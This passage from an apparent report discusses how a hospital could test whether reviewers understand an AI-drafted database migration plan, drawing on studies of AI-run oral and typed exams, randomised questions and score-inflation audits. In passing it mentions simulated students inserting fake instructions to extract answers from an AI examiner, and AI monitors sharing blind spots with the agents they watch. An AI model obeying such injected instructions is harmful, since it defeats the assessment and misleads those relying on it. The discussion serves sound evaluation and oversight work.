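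The auditor in Case A exposed a gap in much the same way, by asking where the code did what the team's lead had described. Follow-ups like these used to require a knowledgeable person for every interview. In 2025 and 2026, several universities tried having AI models ask the questions.

#### Spoken exams at New York University

In *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI*, Ipeirotis and Rizakos (2026) gave oral exams to 73 business students over two terms. Many had submitted good written work but couldn't explain their decisions when questioned in class. An AI voice asked each student about their own project and then about a case from the course. Three language models marked each transcript, read one another's assessments and revised their marks.

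A 30-minute exam cost about $3.40 when the monthly voice subscription didn't cover it. In surveys, 70 percent of respondents in the first term and 66 percent in the second agreed that the exam had tested their actual understanding.

Ipeirotis and Rizakos expect a scripted answer to fail within one or two follow-up questions, but they didn't test this. They add that a student who has rehearsed enough to handle any follow-up has learned the material. That is fair for a university course, but a reviewer may not learn the plan until after she has approved it. They concede that a student could repeat answers from a second AI system through a headset and no one could tell.

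The examiner also asked two or more questions at once in 31 percent of its questioning turns in the first term. The researchers told the graders to mark only the parts a student had answered. This was fair to students, but the same rule could let a reviewer answer the easy part and ignore the rest. A program that detected multiple questions and made the model try again reduced the share to 11 percent.

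#### Typed exams at the University of Illinois

In *Scalable Conversational Assessment*, Challen and Zilles (2026) used two AI models to give a typed exam. One model talks to the student but never sees the answers, so it has none to give away if the student tries to extract them. The other has the answers and the marking guide, and tells the first what to ask next. The median exam cost $0.27.

To test the system, Challen and Zilles had language models play the students. A model playing an ignorant student might still know about a real topic from its training, so the researchers invented a scientific method called the Korvath Procedure. Six of the simulated students knew nothing about it and tried to pass in other ways, such as making things up confidently or inserting fake instructions. All six failed, but this is weaker evidence for the system than it seems, because the researchers had revised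 the system until it gave the grades they wanted.

The system graded real students generously, giving the top grade to 20 of 40 attempts in a small course. A different model that read the complete transcripts afterwards gave the top grade to only two. Two human markers agreed exactly on only six of ten transcripts, so it isn't clear which grades were right.

The main disagreement was over hints. Under the marking guide, students earned full credit only for what they volunteered, but the live system often gave full credit for points that the examiner's follow-up questions had drawn out. Challen and Zilles reproduced the problem with a simulated student who knew everything but revealed only one fact per question. The simulated student should have earned at most the second-highest grade but got the highest. They now plan to take the final grade from a separate reading of the whole transcript.

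The same thing could easily happen at the hospital. If an examiner asks, "And what about the orders that doctors wrote on paper?", the reviewer learns that something is wrong with them. She may work out the rest on the spot, but nobody will know whether she would have noticed the flaw on her own.

Interviews can also change how people prepare. In the programming course that Fowles and colleagues studied, 45 of 91 students said they spent more time preparing as the term went on, and 23 said they spent more time reading their code. One student prepared less because they had started making sure the code made sense while writing it. A hospital would likewise want its reviewers to make sure a plan makes sense while they are reviewing it.

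### Drawing questions at random from outside

The hospital could ask someone at another hospital to choose the questions. She could list 12 kinds of change, such as a delay, a missing member of staff or a lost password, and combine each with one of the plan's seven steps. That gives 84 possible questions. If she draws five at random, a reviewer whose manager has prepared her for ten of the 84 would be asked, on average, fewer than one of the ten.

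Some combinations won't make sense, and the outsider can draw again. Others will lead to questions that nobody would have thought of. If she draws "missing staff" and step 6, she might ask what happens if two of the four people who enter the paper orders are ill. The answer is that cancelled drugs would stay on the nurses' screens even longer.

Ordinary code should pick the questions at random, because an AI model may favor some of them. Ipeirotis and Rizakos told their AI examiner to pick one of eight cases at random, and it picked the same one in six of the first seven exams. When they removed that case, it picked another in 14 of the next 22. Any student who noticed could have told the others what to prepare. The next term, ordinary code picked the cases, and no case came up in more than 22 percent of the exams.

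An outside examiner has less reason than the reviewer's manager to want the reviewer to pass, but needs access to the plan and enough time to understand it. Two hospitals that examine each other's reviewers might also go easy on each other.

#### Can people practise for questions they haven't seen?

Keeping the questions secret may help less than it used to. Wang, Prendergast and Lottridge (2025), in *New Exam Security Questions in the AI Era*, had AI models write questions for a US family-medicine exam using only public descriptions of what doctors do. They compared these with questions an AI model wrote using the exam board's confidential guidelines and sample questions.

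The two sets of questions about high blood pressure scored 0.84 to 0.87 for similarity, depending on the model, on one scale where 1 means identical. The questions written with confidential guidance were about as similar to one another, at 0.86. For the broader topic of vaccination, the two sets scored only 0.42 to 0.47. These figures measure wording and subject matter, so they don't show that practising on such questions would raise scores on the check. But they suggest that a reviewer who knows the check's topics could use an AI tool to produce realistic practice questions, especially if the topics are narrow.

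In *Scalable Generation and Validation of Isomorphic Physics Problems with GenAI*, Liu, Murch and colleagues (2026) used AI to write banks of physics problems that tested the same ideas with different stories and numbers. They let students practise on the banks for one to three weeks, then drew each student's exam problems at random from the same banks. The researchers hoped that memorising so many problems would take more effort than learning the physics. They didn't compare the exam results with scores on unseen kinds of problem, so the results don't show whether the students' knowledge went beyond the banks.

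#### Limiting how often a question appears

Exam organisers can also set an exposure limit, a maximum number of times they will use a question before retiring it. Suppose the hospital has 200 templates and draws five at random for each check. After *m* checks, the share of templates that a reviewer has seen is about

1 − (1 − 5/200)ᵐ.

If she has to pass a check on five plans a day, she will have seen about 92 percent of the templates after 20 working days. If the hospital checks her on only a random one in ten of those plans, she will have seen about 22 percent. Less frequent checks may therefore keep the questions unfamiliar better than a bigger question bank would.

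The limit should apply to templates, because changing the lag from 40 minutes to 25 produces a new question that people can answer by the same method. If the hospital uses each template only once, no reviewer can learn from earlier questions, but the hospital finds out whether a template is too hard or badly worded only after using it. There seems to be no experiment showing where to set the limit for a short check like this one.

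### Monitoring the check

The hospital can measure the check's no-text baseline by testing technical staff who have never taken the check and regular reviewers who haven't seen this plan. Suppose the technical staff get 30 percent right and the regular reviewers get 55 percent. Cues and general knowledge could explain the 30 percent. The other 25 points probably come from familiarity with the check, or from knowing the hospital's systems better.

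The hospital could separate those two explanations by repeating the exercise with a plan for an invented system that neither group knows, much as Challen and Zilles invented the Korvath Procedure. If the regular reviewers still did much better than the other group without reading the plan, it would be because they had learned the check's patterns.

The hospital should also include audit items and track how scores on them and on the usual questions change.

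| | Usual questions | Audit items | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 70% | 62% | 8 points |
| June | 88% | 64% | 24 points |

Scores on the usual questions have risen by 18 points, but the gap has grown by 16, so nearly all of the improvement may be score inflation. The hospital should then stop using the most familiar templates and look at what reviewers have been practising.

The comparison also needs enough answers to distinguish a real change from chance. If each percentage for the usual questions comes from 1,000 answers and each percentage for the audit items from 200, chance could move the gap by about 10 points in either direction. With only 25 audit answers a month, chance could move it by about 27 points, so a rise of 16 would mean very little. A small hospital might have to combine several months of answers or share its audit items with other hospitals.

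Koretz and Béguin suggest giving the audit items to only a random sample of people, which helps keep the items unfamiliar to everyone else. They also suggest pairing each audit item with a usual question on the same subject, which makes the comparison more precise. For example, the question about a lagging copy could be paired with one where the reviewer reads a log of the copying and says what a nurse would see at 22:25.

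### Problems that better questions create

After a dozen questions about delays, reviewers will learn to write down the times and subtract, whether or not they know what the steps do. Every format eventually becomes familiar in this way, so the hospital needs to keep introducing new kinds of question.

New questions also vary in difficulty, so passing the check depends partly on luck. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment fixed the hidden defect in 75 percent of attempts at one task but 8 percent at another. Liu and colleagues compared versions of questions within 20 physics question banks. The versions clearly differed in difficulty in five banks. They found no significant difference in the other 15, but they could easily have missed one because each version had only a handful of answers.

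Testing questions on AI models first can catch some bad ones. In one of Liu and colleagues' problems, a stunt performer fell 15 metres onto a mat, and the text didn't make clear where the 15 metres ended. The models did badly on it, and students asked about the same ambiguity during the exam. But among 13 question banks that both students and models tried, testing on the models identified only two of the three that were uneven for students and wrongly flagged two others. *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs* (2026), a study of Brazil's national school-leaving exam, also concludes that language models are useful for screening questions but not yet reliable enough to judge difficulty alone.

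Some people who understand the plan will fail if the questions are harder. If such a reviewer has an 80 percent chance of getting each question right, she will get all five right only about a third of the time. With a pass mark of three, she will pass 94 percent of the time, while someone with a 25 percent chance on each question will pass about 10 percent of the time. The hospital could also try the questions on the engineers who run the old database. If they get a question wrong, it probably needs work.

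Spoken questions can also be unfair to people who need time to think or who struggle to answer in English. In the first term at New York University, the AI examiner asked "Are you there?" if a student was silent for more than about five seconds. The limit rose to 15 seconds the next term, but students still complained that the examiner interrupted their thinking. One international student knew the material but struggled to explain it in English under pressure. A reviewer working out what a nurse would see at 22:30 needs a copy of the plan, a pencil and a few minutes of quiet.

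The AI system that writes the questions may have the same blind spots as the one that wrote the plan. If the planner missed the danger of entering the paper orders at 23:00, a question writer based on the same model may miss it too. It might write a question about when staff enter the paper orders and mark "23:00" as correct. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* raises the same concern about AI monitors, which may share blind spots with the agents they monitor.

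Using a different model should help, since the systems Litvak tested caught partly different errors. But the errors they all missed were omissions, and this plan's flaw is much like one, because the plan lacks a step to update the screens before nurses rely on them. The hospital should therefore have people who use the database write some of the questions, since a nurse who works on Saturday nights might ask about the cancelled drug straight away.
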